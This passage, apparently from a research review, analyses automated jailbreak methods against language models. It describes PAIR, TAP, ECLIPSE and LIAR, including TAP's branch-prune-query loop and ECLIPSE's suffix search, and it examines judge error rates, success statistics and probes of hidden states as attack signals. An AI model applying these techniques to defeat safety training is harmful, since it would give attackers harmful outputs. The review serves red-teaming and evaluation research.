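Chao and colleagues also removed parts of the attacker's instructions. Without the human-written example prompts, success against Vicuna fell from 93% to 76%. Without the assessment step, in which the attacker model reasons about how to improve on its last failed prompt, success fell only to 87%. When they tested only the kind of instruction that tells the attacker to use role-play, the attacker found 82 of the 88 jailbreaks. PAIR's success on Vicuna may therefore come more from starting with a good strategy than from refining it.

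### TAP

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR so that the search could compare attempts and keep the better ones. Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), uses an attacker model and an evaluator model. Each round has four steps:

1. Branch. For every prompt still in the search, the attacker model writes four revisions, using the history of that branch.
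2. Prune. The evaluator compares each revision with the original request and discards any that ask for something else.
3. Query. The program sends the remaining revisions to the target, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
4. Keep the best. If more than ten prompts remain, the program keeps the ten with the highest scores.

TAP searches for up to ten rounds. If it made only one revision per prompt and pruned nothing, it would be the same as a single stream of PAIR.

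In the invented run above, TAP's evaluator would probably have discarded P₃ before it reached the target, because its question was milder. This check guards against intent drift and uses no target queries. The evaluator's scores from 1 to 10 could also have separated R₁ from R₂, if it detected a difference between the two refusals. If it gave every refusal a 1, the last step would keep ten prompts more or less at random, because TAP breaks ties arbitrarily.

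On 50 harmful requests, with Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator, TAP beat PAIR on all nine targets. It succeeded on 90% of requests against GPT-4, compared with 60% for PAIR, and on 94% against GPT-4o, compared with 78%. Against Claude 3 Opus the rates were 60% and 24%. Both again did poorly against Llama-2 7B, succeeding on 4% and 0% of requests.

Mehrotra and colleagues include failed requests in their average query counts and Chao and colleagues do not, so the two papers' averages can't be compared directly. TAP also has a higher query limit than PAIR. Its settings allow up to 340 queries per request, while PAIR's limit was presumably 60, since it averaged exactly 60 on Llama-2, where it never succeeded. The higher limit made little difference on GPT-4, where TAP averaged 28.8 queries and PAIR 39.6. On Claude 3 Opus, however, TAP averaged 116.2 queries and PAIR 55.0, so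 some of TAP's advantage there may come from making more attempts.

To find out which parts of TAP mattered, Mehrotra and colleagues removed branching and off-topic pruning in turn, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target.

| Version | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |
| Without off-topic pruning | 72% | 55.4 |

Without pruning, TAP needed about two and a half times as many queries, although the paper's text says "nearly twice". Its success rate also fell from 84% to 72%, even though this version sends everything the full one would and more. Mehrotra and colleagues explain that off-topic prompts can fill all ten places at the end of a round and push out the on-topic ones. But the difference is only six of 50 requests and could be chance.

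The gap for branching is 18 requests, which is harder to dismiss but may still overstate the benefit. The version without branching makes only one revision per step and so sends few queries. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore ran it 40 times on each request and counted a success if any run succeeded. Forty runs of ten steps could send 400 queries for a request that fails. More than half the requests failed, yet the average was only 33.1 queries. Many runs must have ended early, probably because the off-topic check had discarded their only revision. Full TAP would have had three others to continue with.

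### ECLIPSE

PAIR and TAP rewrite the whole request. *An Optimizable Suffix Is Worth A Thousand Templates* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ECLIPSE, which leaves the request unchanged and adds a short suffix, as GCG does. A language model writes the suffix, so the attacker needs no gradients.

ECLIPSE follows OPRO closely. In each round, the attacker model reads the harmful request and up to ten earlier suffixes with their scores. Half are the best so far, and half are chosen at random to keep the search from settling too early on one idea. The model proposes eight new suffixes, and the program sends the request to the target once with each. A classifier built on RoBERTa, a small language model, scores every reply from 0 for harmless to 1 for openly harmful. The search stops when a score passes a threshold, or after 50 rounds (400 queries).

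The attacker model in ECLIPSE never receives the target's replies. In the invented run, it would have received three suffixes, each with a score instead of a reply. These scores can vary more finely than PAIR's 0 or 1, but the attacker would not see the reason for refusal in R₂. Because the classifier scores only what the target wrote, two plain refusals are both likely to score close to 0.

By default, the target is also the attacker, so a safety-trained model writes suffixes to jailbreak itself. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 100 harmful questions, then repeated the test without giving the attacker the list of earlier suffixes and scores.

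| Target | ECLIPSE | ECLIPSE without the history | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 75% | 35% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 99% | 94% | 81% |
| Falcon 7B | 98% | 97% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 95% | – |

On the three easier targets, removing the history made almost no difference to the success rate but lengthened the search. On Vicuna, for example, the average number of rounds rose from 3.4 to 9.2. On Llama-2, where unguided attempts most often failed, removing the history cut the success rate by more than half. This is some of the clearest evidence that scored feedback helps a language model find jailbreaks. More attempts per round also helped. With 32 suffixes per round instead of eight, ECLIPSE succeeded on 97% of the questions put to Llama-2.

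These results can be reconciled with Zhang and colleagues' finding that small models optimise poorly, even though all three open models here have 7 billion parameters. ECLIPSE needs only one success in 400 tries, whereas a maths instruction has to help on many problems. Llama-2 7B, the best attacker of the three in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, was also the only small model that gained from OPRO in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

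The success rates are probably too high. Jiang and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrase and was rated harmful by the same classifier that guided the search, so any suffix that exploited the classifier's mistakes would count as a jailbreak. On a second set of 66 questions, they report that PAIR succeeded on 53% against Llama-2 and 100% against GPT-3.5, far above the 4% and 51% found by its designers, Chao and colleagues. The larger budget, 400 prompts instead of 90, accounts for some of the difference, but the judge and the questions had also changed. On the same 66 questions, ECLIPSE succeeded on 74% against Llama-2 and 94% against GPT-3.5. It used more queries than PAIR on GPT-3.5 (18.4 versus 11.8) but took about half the time because its prompts are shorter.

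### Results against models of 2025 and 2026

PAIR and TAP are now standard baselines, the older methods that researchers run for comparison when they propose a new attack. The following tests include newer targets:

- Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, looked at the first ten queries of each attack, with Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker.
- Nafi, Suya and colleagues (2026), in *LASH*, allowed up to 160 queries.
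- *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares combinations of defences and includes TAP among its attacks.
- Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests, using open models without safety training as attackers. A reply counted only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, called it harmful.

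| Target | Test | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Tan and colleagues | 39% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Tan and colleagues | 22% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Tan and colleagues | 2% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Nafi and colleagues | 1% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* | – | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Franco | 7.7% (partial run) | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Franco | 4.7% (partial run) | 5.0% |
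| Claude Fable 5.1 | Franco | – | 8.8% |

TAP did at least as well as PAIR wherever both were tested, though the difference was small on the Claude models that Franco tested. Both methods still work on some requests to every model in the table, but much less often than the early papers reported for GPT-4, except against some of the smaller and cheaper models. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) scored models for resistance to PAIR, with 100 as the safest score, and found a similarly wide range. The scores were 96 for Claude 4.5, 75 for GPT-5, 38 for Grok 4.1, 20 for Gemini 3 and 5 for GPT-4o. These scores are for whole services, with the companies' content filters left on.

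Success rates from different tests are hard to compare, even for the same attack and target. TAP succeeded on 94% of requests against GPT-4o in Mehrotra and colleagues' tests, but on 36% in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. Against Vicuna, it succeeded on 98% in Mehrotra and colleagues' tests and on 17% in Nafi and colleagues'. Those two tests used different sizes of Vicuna, but size alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) finds that even the ranking of attacks depends on the scoring method.

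Franco's two-stage judging suggests how large this effect can be. A single model scored the replies during the search, and the five judges later reviewed the apparent successes. Only 15.5% of PAIR's apparent successes against Opus 4.8 passed the review. This lowered PAIR's success rate from about 49%, almost the same as the 48% that Chao and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in 2024, to 7.7%.

The choice of attacker model can distort the results. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR, TAP and two other attacks on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They first fine-tuned the attackers to remove their safety training, so that attackers' refusals would not affect the results. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For most targets,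 success fell quickly once the target scored higher than the attacker. Four early Llama models were harder to attack than their scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues take as a sign that heavy safety training can protect a model from a more capable attacker.

Tan and colleagues' attacker, Mixtral, dates from 2023, and their three commercial targets are all much newer. Their low success rates on Claude Haiku 5.5 may therefore partly reflect a weak attacker, and the same loop with a stronger model might do better. Franco used more recent attackers but switched attackers before testing Fable 5.1, so the apparent decline in safety from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 may be due to that change.

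Franco limited TAP to three rounds, and the first round produced slightly more than half of its successes against both Fable models. Against Fable 5.1, a method that rewrites the request once in a persuasive style, with no feedback, succeeded on 7.6% of requests, close to TAP's 8.8%. Against Fable 5, it succeeded on only 0.4%, compared with TAP's 5.0%. TAP's advantage there could come from its feedback or from its larger number of attempts. Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of the attempts with these two methods, which left the attacker without even the wording of a refusal to work with.

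## Why the search often misses the boundary

A revised prompt misses the boundary if the target still refuses it, or if it drifts so far from the original request that the answer is useless to the attacker. Trying to avoid the first failure can lead to the second, because the easiest way to turn a refusal into an answer is to ask for something milder.

### Falling short and drifting

If the judge makes no mistakes, the success probability c(x) is the product of two others:

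c(x) = a(x) × u(x)

Let a(x) be the probability that the target answers instead of refusing, and u(x) the probability that an answer serves the original request. A prompt that falls short has a low a(x), and one that drifts has a low u(x). Suppose a blunt request has a(x) = 0.01 and u(x) = 0.9, and a milder rewrite has a(x) = 0.6 and u(x) = 0.01. The rewrite gets 60 times as many answers, but the product of the two probabilities, c(x), falls from 0.009 to 0.006, so an attacker who only counted refusals would mistake the rewrite for progress.

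u(x) is also low when the prompt asks for the right thing but the answer is vague, wrong or incoherent. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated sampling, measures something close to u(x). It separates refusals, successes and a band of replies that are neither, then computes the chance of success among replies that do not open with a refusal.

Human labels suggest that u(x) is often low. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) used 330 replies from GPT-4o mini to eight kinds of attack, including PAIR. None was a refusal, but human labellers judged only 73 (22%) to be successful jailbreaks.

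In some of these misses, the target neither refuses nor helps. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested an attack that translates a request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic and translates the reply back. For 31 of 50 requests to Vicuna, the reply chosen for scoring was just the request translated back into English. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, report a similar failure of their own attack, LIAR, which adds a short passage of ordinary text to the end of a request. In one case the added text stopped mid-sentence, and the target completed the sentence without giving any help, which a check for refusal phrases counted as a success.

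Beetham and colleagues warn that longer additions to a prompt are more likely to change the overall request. They left PAIR and TAP out of their main comparison because rewriting a whole prompt can shift its meaning by an unknown amount. TAP's off-topic check reduces this risk, but it evaluates only the prompt, so it can't detect when an on-topic prompt gets an empty answer.

### How little a refusal reveals

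An attacker could in principle avoid both kinds of miss by measuring c(x) after each change and keeping the changes that raise it, but this is impractical far from the boundary. The following illustration shows why, using log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)), to measure progress. On the S-shaped curve that PopSkipJump uses, log-odds rise in proportion to the distance travelled if there are no background errors.

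| Change in c(x) | Step in log-odds | Samples of each prompt needed to detect it | Average queries until the better prompt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 2.3 | about 1,060 | 100 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.8 | about 97 | 1.7 |

The sample sizes are for a two-sided test that wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none, and detects a real one 80% of the time. The first step is almost three times as long as the second but takes 11 times as many samples to detect. Comparing the two weak prompts would take more than 2,100 queries, but PAIR's limit is 90.

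An attacker could act on much weaker evidence than a scientist would need, but a single verdict rarely provides even that. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only when both outcomes are equally likely. At c(x) = 0.01 it carries at most 0.08 bits, and at c(x) = 0.001 at most about 0.01 bits.

The last column of the table suggests that when prompts are far from the boundary, trying until one attempt succeeds can take fewer queries than measuring progress. The better of the two weak prompts would succeed after 100 queries on average, long before the attacker could show that it was better.

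These figures assume a temperature above zero and exclude any information in the refusal's wording. A refusal that names a reason can provide far more than a fraction of a bit, but a stock phrase adds nothing.

### The judge as a stand-in for the boundary

The attacker sees only the judge's verdicts, so the search moves towards prompts that the judge accepts. If the judge is wrong, the search leads to the wrong boundary. Chao and colleagues compared six possible judges for PAIR on 100 pairs of prompts and replies, about half of them jailbreaks. Three experts labelled each pair, and the majority vote set the final label. In the table, a false positive is a failed attempt that the judge accepts, and a false negative is a jailbreak that it rejects.

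| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| List of refusal phrases | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| BERT classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% |

Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because it is an open model and they wanted few false positives. They describe its false positive rate as the lowest, although the BERT classifier's was lower. Its false negative rate was high, at almost half the jailbreaks in the sample. When Llama Guard misses a jailbreak during the search, PAIR reports a failure to the attacker model, which then revises a prompt that already worked.

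Even a low false positive rate causes trouble when real successes are rare. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 candidates and 20 of them (2%) truly succeed.

| Judge | Real successes accepted | Failures accepted | Share of accepted candidates that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 11 | 69 | 13% |
| GPT-4 | 19 | 157 | 11% |

With Llama Guard as the judge, the apparent success rate would be about 8%, four times the true rate. If half the attempts were jailbreaks, 88% of the replies it accepted would be real jailbreaks, so its performance on a balanced sample is a poor guide to its performance in a search, where jailbreaks are much rarer.

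The example assumes that Llama Guard accepts 7% of failures of every kind, which is almost certainly too pessimistic. The figure rests on three or four replies. In PAIR's test against Claude 2, Llama Guard accepted none of about 9,000 replies, so it must rarely accept plain refusals. The errors are more likely to come from replies that neither refuse nor help, and a search produces more of those as it gets better at avoiding refusals. False positives can still outnumber real successes in practice, as they did in Franco's review of PAIR's apparent successes.

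Repeated attempts make the problem worse. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* calculates that if a judge mistakes 1% of failed attempts for successes, and its errors are independent, it would count 39.5% of requests as jailbroken after 50 failed attempts at each. Each false positive also ends the search for that request.

More recent judges do better. Mu compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies, using the same language model for the five that need a general-purpose one. JADES was the most accurate on both sets, though its creators built one of them. It splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It accepted 5.8% of failures on the first set and 3.9% on the second, which is harder and contains no refusals. On the second set, 35.3% of the replies that the judge from the JailbreakBench test suite accepted were failures.

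Even JADES would not fully solve the problem of rare successes. Mu's figures for the harder set imply that it accepted about 92% of real jailbreaks. At the error rates implied by those figures, if 2% of candidates truly succeeded, only about a third of those JADES accepted would be real jailbreaks.

### Inflated success counts

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much earlier judges exaggerated how well jailbreaks worked. Five people rated 1,361 replies from four models, covering 17 jailbreaks, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, checking for refusal phrases overestimated the human score by 0.48, and PAIR's scoring prompt overestimated it by 0.15. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ranking of jailbreaks by phrase checking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so a researcher who relied on it would have tended to prefer the worse jailbreaks.

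Their own judge, StrongREJECT, uses a language model to rate each reply:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal therefore scores zero, as does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing. The first factor corresponds to a(x) and the second to u(x). The score's average absolute error was about 0.08, compared with 0.21 for PAIR's scoring prompt.

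The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of target. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* ran a small version of PAIR on 50 requests, with at most nine replies per request, and scored the results in three ways.

| Target | No refusal phrase | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 88% | 60% | 8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 44% | 34% |
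| Qwen3 8B | 90% | 34% | 20% |

PAIR worked almost as well on Llama 2 as on Vicuna by the first measure, but was about four times as successful on Vicuna by the last. The lowest figures may not be accurate, because nobody has checked this Qwen3 judge against human labels, and the same model guided PAIR's search. Which judge is stricter also depends on the attack. For DeepInception, which wraps the request in nested layers of fiction, the fine-tuned classifier found no successes, while the Qwen3 judge accepted 37%.

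Souly and colleagues attribute much of the exaggeration to a loss of quality, since jailbreaks that overcome refusal tend to make the model less capable. They ran two experiments to separate the quality of answers from the model's willingness to give them. In one, they applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model without safety training that would answer anyway. In the other, they applied the same jailbreaks to ordinary exam questions and sent them to GPT-4o. In both, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce worse answers.

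PAIR and PAP, two attacks that use a language model, were the most effective of the 37 jailbreaks on safety-trained models, even by StrongREJECT's stricter standard. PAP rewrites a request in persuasive language. Souly and colleagues saw the loss of quality especially in jailbreaks that disguise a request in an unusual encoding. The inflated counts therefore show only that sentence-level attacks succeed less often than early papers reported, not that they fail.

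In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much jailbreaks reduce a model's accuracy, using questions with known answers. They trained models to refuse harmless questions on subjects such as maths and biology, then broke those refusals with eight jailbreaks. All eight got past the refusals on maths, but accuracy fell by up to 92%.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to biology questions on five Claude models and found that the loss shrank as the models became more capable. With Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, the loss was minimal for nearly all the attacks. It persisted on tasks that need a lot of reasoning and appeared substantial in early tests of agents. Most of these jailbreaks would not get past the classifiers that currently protect deployed models, so the result concerns the quality of an answer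 once an attacker has one. For the strongest models, an on-topic answer is now more likely to be useful, so drift is the larger threat to u(x).

### Where researchers place the blame

Several papers explain why these searches often miss the target's decision boundary. Each also proposes a new attack, so its explanation may be biased towards faults that the attack fixes.

Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, blame sparse feedback. They argue that a yes-or-no verdict measures final success but gives little information about the intermediate stages, and that this matters most against models trained to resist such attacks. They want a more gradual signal, such as the probability that the target opens with a compliant phrase. The arithmetic above supports their argument, but it covers only the verdict, not the wording of the reply.

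Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Untargeted Jailbreak Attack*, point out that black-box attacks often wrap a request in a plausible scenario, but that a safety-trained model may still refuse it. A scenario's plausibility to a human reader therefore doesn't show whether the target will accept it. They attribute the weakness of black-box attacks to the lack of gradients, but their evidence for this is thin. PAP was the only attack they tested that they class as black-box, and it picks from preset rewriting styles and doesn't revise in response to refusals.

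Their results also show that the detailed signal from gradients helps only if it tracks the right behaviour. GCG optimises for a response that opens with a phrase such as "Sure, here is", but Llama 3 usually starts its answers with "Here". Huang and colleagues blame this mismatch for GCG's success rate of only 50% on Llama 3 after 100 steps.

In *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) trace refusals to a few sensitive parts of the prompt. An attack that changes words without knowing which ones matter wastes most of its queries. For example, if three words in a 50-word prompt caused the refusal, changing one word at random would miss all three 94% of the time. Chen and colleagues report that concentrating on the sensitive parts achieved a 90% success rate with over 70% fewer queries than rival methods.

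This criticism has been made of both PAIR and attacks that mutate prompts at random, but it fits PAIR less well. PAIR's attacker model can use a refusal to predict which part of the request caused it, then rewrite that part. It can test the prediction only by sending another prompt. If several parts each cause a refusal, the target still refuses after one is fixed, so the attacker model gets no evidence that the change helped.

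### The case for sampling without aiming

In best-of-N sampling, the attacker generates N candidates independently, without steering them toward the target's decision boundary, then sends them all and needs only one to work. LIAR uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as the attacker. GPT-2 continues the harmful request with up to 30 tokens of ordinary text, and the program sends the request and its continuation to the target. GPT-2 has no special training for the task, receives no feedback and takes a fraction of a second per candidate.

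With 100 attempts at each of 104 harmful requests, LIAR succeeded at least once on 97% of the requests against Vicuna 7B, 96% against Llama 3.3 70B, 59% against GPT-4.1 mini and 37% against GPT-4.1. Sending each request unchanged 100 times to Vicuna 7B worked on only 7%, so most of LIAR's success against that model came from varying the prompt.

Variety mattered more than the quality of each attempt. Replacing GPT-2 with Llama 2's chat version as the attacker raised the first-attempt success rate against Vicuna 7B from 13% to 33%. Within 100 attempts, however, Llama 2's success rate reached only 41%, compared with 97% for GPT-2.

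Beetham and colleagues also prove a bound on how far LIAR can fall short of an ideal attacker:

gap ≤ KL(ρ*, ρ₀)/(N − 1)

ρ₀ is the attacker model's distribution over added texts, and ρ* is the ideal attacker's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ. It doesn't depend on N, so the bound shrinks as the number of attempts grows.

The bound doesn't guarantee success, because the proof measures the gap by rank. It replaces each text's score R with log F(R), where F(R) is the share of the attacker model's texts that score lower than R. The best of 100 random texts will on average outrank about 99% of what the attacker model writes, whatever the target. For Vicuna, the top 1% usually includes a working jailbreak, but for a better-defended model it may consist entirely of refused prompts. Sampling N texts is enough when at least about one in N of the attacker model's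 prompts would work, and an attacker can't learn from the theorem whether that is so.

The results for Llama 2 show what happens when it is not. The table compares LIAR's measured success with the success expected from its first-attempt rate if every request were equally hard and every attempt independent.

| Target | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
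| Vicuna 7B, measured | 12.6% | 53.1% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Vicuna 7B, predicted | – | 74% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, measured | 0.65% | 2.3% | 3.9% | 9.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, predicted | – | 6.3% | 48% | 99.9% |

Llama 2's low average success rate is taken over a few requests that work fairly often and many that almost never do. With more attempts, the attack soon succeeds on all of the first group but on few of the second.

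*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models such differences by giving each request its own success probability θ, drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The predicted success rate after N attempts is then

ASR(N) = 1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β)

where α and β set the shape of the curve and B is the beta function. *Depth, Not Breadth* found that even this was not flexible enough for its data. Some requests worked on nearly every draw, others worked rarely, and a large share never worked in 100 draws. It had to add a separate group of requests with θ = 0. An attacker can't be sure that any particular request belongs to that group, since 100 failures in a row are still compatible with a θ of up to about 3%.

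LIAR's success rates also come from a lenient test. Beetham and colleagues counted a reply as a success if its first 30 or so tokens contained no refusal phrase, which measures a(x) but not u(x). They acknowledge that permissive judges can produce false positives. Lengthening the replies from 32 to 150 tokens lowered the success rate against Vicuna 7B from 96% to 88%, and a stricter judge would probably lower it further.

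*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* measured the effect of repeated sampling without relying only on refusal phrases. It sent each of 50 unchanged harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times at a temperature of 0.8. None of the requests had worked on a single attempt. After 100 attempts, every request had at least one reply without a refusal phrase, though some of these replies were incoherent. The stricter Qwen3 judge accepted a reply for 50% of requests, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%.

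This is hard to reconcile with the 3.9% success rate in LIAR on a model of the same name and size, also after 100 attempts and with more lenient scoring. The sampling settings and the lists of refusal phrases may explain the difference, but neither paper tests this. At the least, the success rate of blind sampling depends heavily on how the target generates its replies.

Sabbaghi and colleagues object that best-of-N can miss solutions that need several successive improvements. Suppose a working prompt needs three separate changes, and a random rewrite has a one in 20 chance of making each. A single random rewrite would make all three only once in 8,000 tries, while a search that could confirm each change as it happened would need about 60. But a yes-or-no verdict stays at "no" until all three changes are in place, so a search with no other information can't confirm them one at a time. Without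 a signal that measures partial progress, a step-by-step search may do little better than sampling and take more work.

Sampling is also limited in practice. Chen and colleagues note that commercial services restrict how fast customers can send queries, and may slow down or suspend an account after repeated failed jailbreaks. A hundred attempts per request would be conspicuous on such a service, though they are easy to make on an attacker's own copy of a model.

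### What PAIR's preference for breadth shows

PAIR defaults to many short streams because the first or second query in a stream often succeeded, which seems to favour sampling over refinement. But success rates would fall in later queries to some extent even if refinement worked well, because easy requests succeed at once and leave the search, so later queries go to the harder ones. The decline reflects this selection as well as any weakness in the attacker model's revisions.

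Beetham and colleagues ran PAIR against GPT-3.5 in two ways, each using 90 queries in total. PAIR succeeded on 98.8% of requests with 30 streams of three queries, and on 92.7% with 90 independent first attempts and no refinement. They conclude that PAIR's success comes mainly from sampling.

That is a fair reading for this target. The percentages match 81 and 76 successes out of 82 requests, and a difference of five could be chance. But both versions were so close to 100% that refinement had little room to help, and it may still have solved most of the requests on which plain sampling failed. The judge, Llama Guard, also accepted about 7% of failures as successes in Chao and colleagues' labelled sample. About 7% of individual queries succeeded in each version, so an unknown share of the successes in both may be false.

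*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also found that breadth helped. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rephrases a request succeeded on 64% of requests with five streams of up to five rewrites each, but on 16% with one stream. The single stream also had a fifth of the queries, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of breadth from that of the number of queries. With the same limit of five replies per request as the single stream, repeating DeepInception's fixed template without feedback succeeded on 66% of requests, far more than the 16% from revising a prompt step by step.

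Both experiments used targets on which jailbreaks often succeed. On Llama 2, where unguided attempts usually fail, ECLIPSE did much better with feedback than without it. But its scores were graded, unlike PAIR's, so the attacker model could sometimes use them to distinguish better failed attempts from worse ones.

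## Finer signals about where the boundary lies

ECLIPSE's graded scores helped against Llama 2 even though they barely separate one plain refusal from another. A score that varied more between refused prompts should help more, provided it rises with c(x), the probability of a successful jailbreak, and the attacker can compute it without the target's weights. Sabbaghi and colleagues favour the probability of a compliant opening. Researchers have also tried using a model's representation of the prompt, the words that cause the refusal, a better judge, and the target's own comparisons between prompts.

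### How harmful a prompt looks inside a model

Harmful and harmless prompts form separate groups in a model's hidden states, so an attacker might measure progress by how far a rewrite moves from one group towards the other. Two attacks from 2025 use this idea. xJailbreak improves its rewrites with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for keeping the original intent and for moving the prompt's embedding towards those of harmless prompts. AGILE uses an open model's activations to guide its edits, then sends the finished prompt to the target. Both can work with text-only access to the target because they take their measurements on another model.

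What such a measurement means depends on why the two groups are separate. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scored each prompt's hidden state h by

s(h) = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂)

where μ₁ is the average hidden state of harmful prompts that the model refused, μ₂ is the average for harmless prompts that it answered, and cos is cosine similarity. A positive score means that the prompt is closer to the refused harmful group.

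The informative cases are harmful prompts the model answered and harmless prompts it refused. At the last token of the user's request, the answered harmful prompts mostly still grouped with the harmful prompts. At the last token of the whole input, after the markers added by the chat format, they grouped with the answered prompts. The refused harmless prompts showed the opposite pattern, grouping with the harmless prompts at the first position and the refused prompts at the second. The model therefore seems to represent harmfulness mainly at the first position and refusal mainly at the second.

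Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the two representations have different effects. They asked a model whether a harmless request could cause harm (the correct answer was "no"). Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "yes", while pushing them along the refusal direction usually didn't, even though the same push makes a model refuse ordinary requests. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. *HARC* (2026), which proposes strengthening safety training by linking the two directions, found the same structure in five model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions differed most in the late layers.

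Movement towards harmless prompts is real progress for an attacker if the measurement reflects refusal. If it reflects harmfulness, the easiest way to raise a reward based on it is to ask for something less harmful, which is intent drift. xJailbreak therefore needs a separate reward for keeping the original intent.

A harmfulness score would also miss jailbreaks that lower the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, persuasive rewrites worked differently, sometimes leading the model to represent a request as harmless.

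Zhao and colleagues built a defence, Latent Guard, from the harmfulness signal. It averages the score across the model's layers and flags a prompt if the average is positive. The table shows how often Latent Guard classified prompts correctly when the model itself had responded wrongly.

| Model | Jailbreaks with token suffixes | Persuasive rewrites | Jailbreak templates | Harmless prompts the model refused | Plain harmful prompts the model answered |
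|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 41.6% | 100% | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% | 91.6% | 54.6% |

Persuasive rewrites are the closest of these to the output of a sentence-level attack. Latent Guard caught between 42% and 75% of them, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe prompts, caught at most 18%. The signal is useful to a defender, but its accuracy varies so much between models of similar size that an attacker can't assume a measurement on one model applies to another.

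### Harm or the appearance of harm

A probe, a classifier trained on a model's hidden states, may also learn how harmful requests are usually phrased instead of what makes them harmful. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last layer of seven open models, using one set of harmful requests and one set of harmless instructions. The probes classified at least 98.8% of new examples from the same sets correctly, but recognised only between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests from two other test sets.

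Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless sentences as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased the sentences from two of the test sets, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, nearly as accurate as the probes.

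The paraphrasing result suggests a possible problem with attacks like xJailbreak. Rephrasing a sentence greatly changed the probes' output without changing how harmful the sentence was. A rewritten prompt could therefore earn a high reward for its style while the target keeps refusing, because the target may respond to something else.

Wang and colleagues' test was hard because a probe trained on one source of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts can do well just by telling the sources apart. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) made this shortcut more difficult by training probes on prompts from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which both kinds contain the same alarming words. One safe prompt is a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt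 that it had not seen in training.

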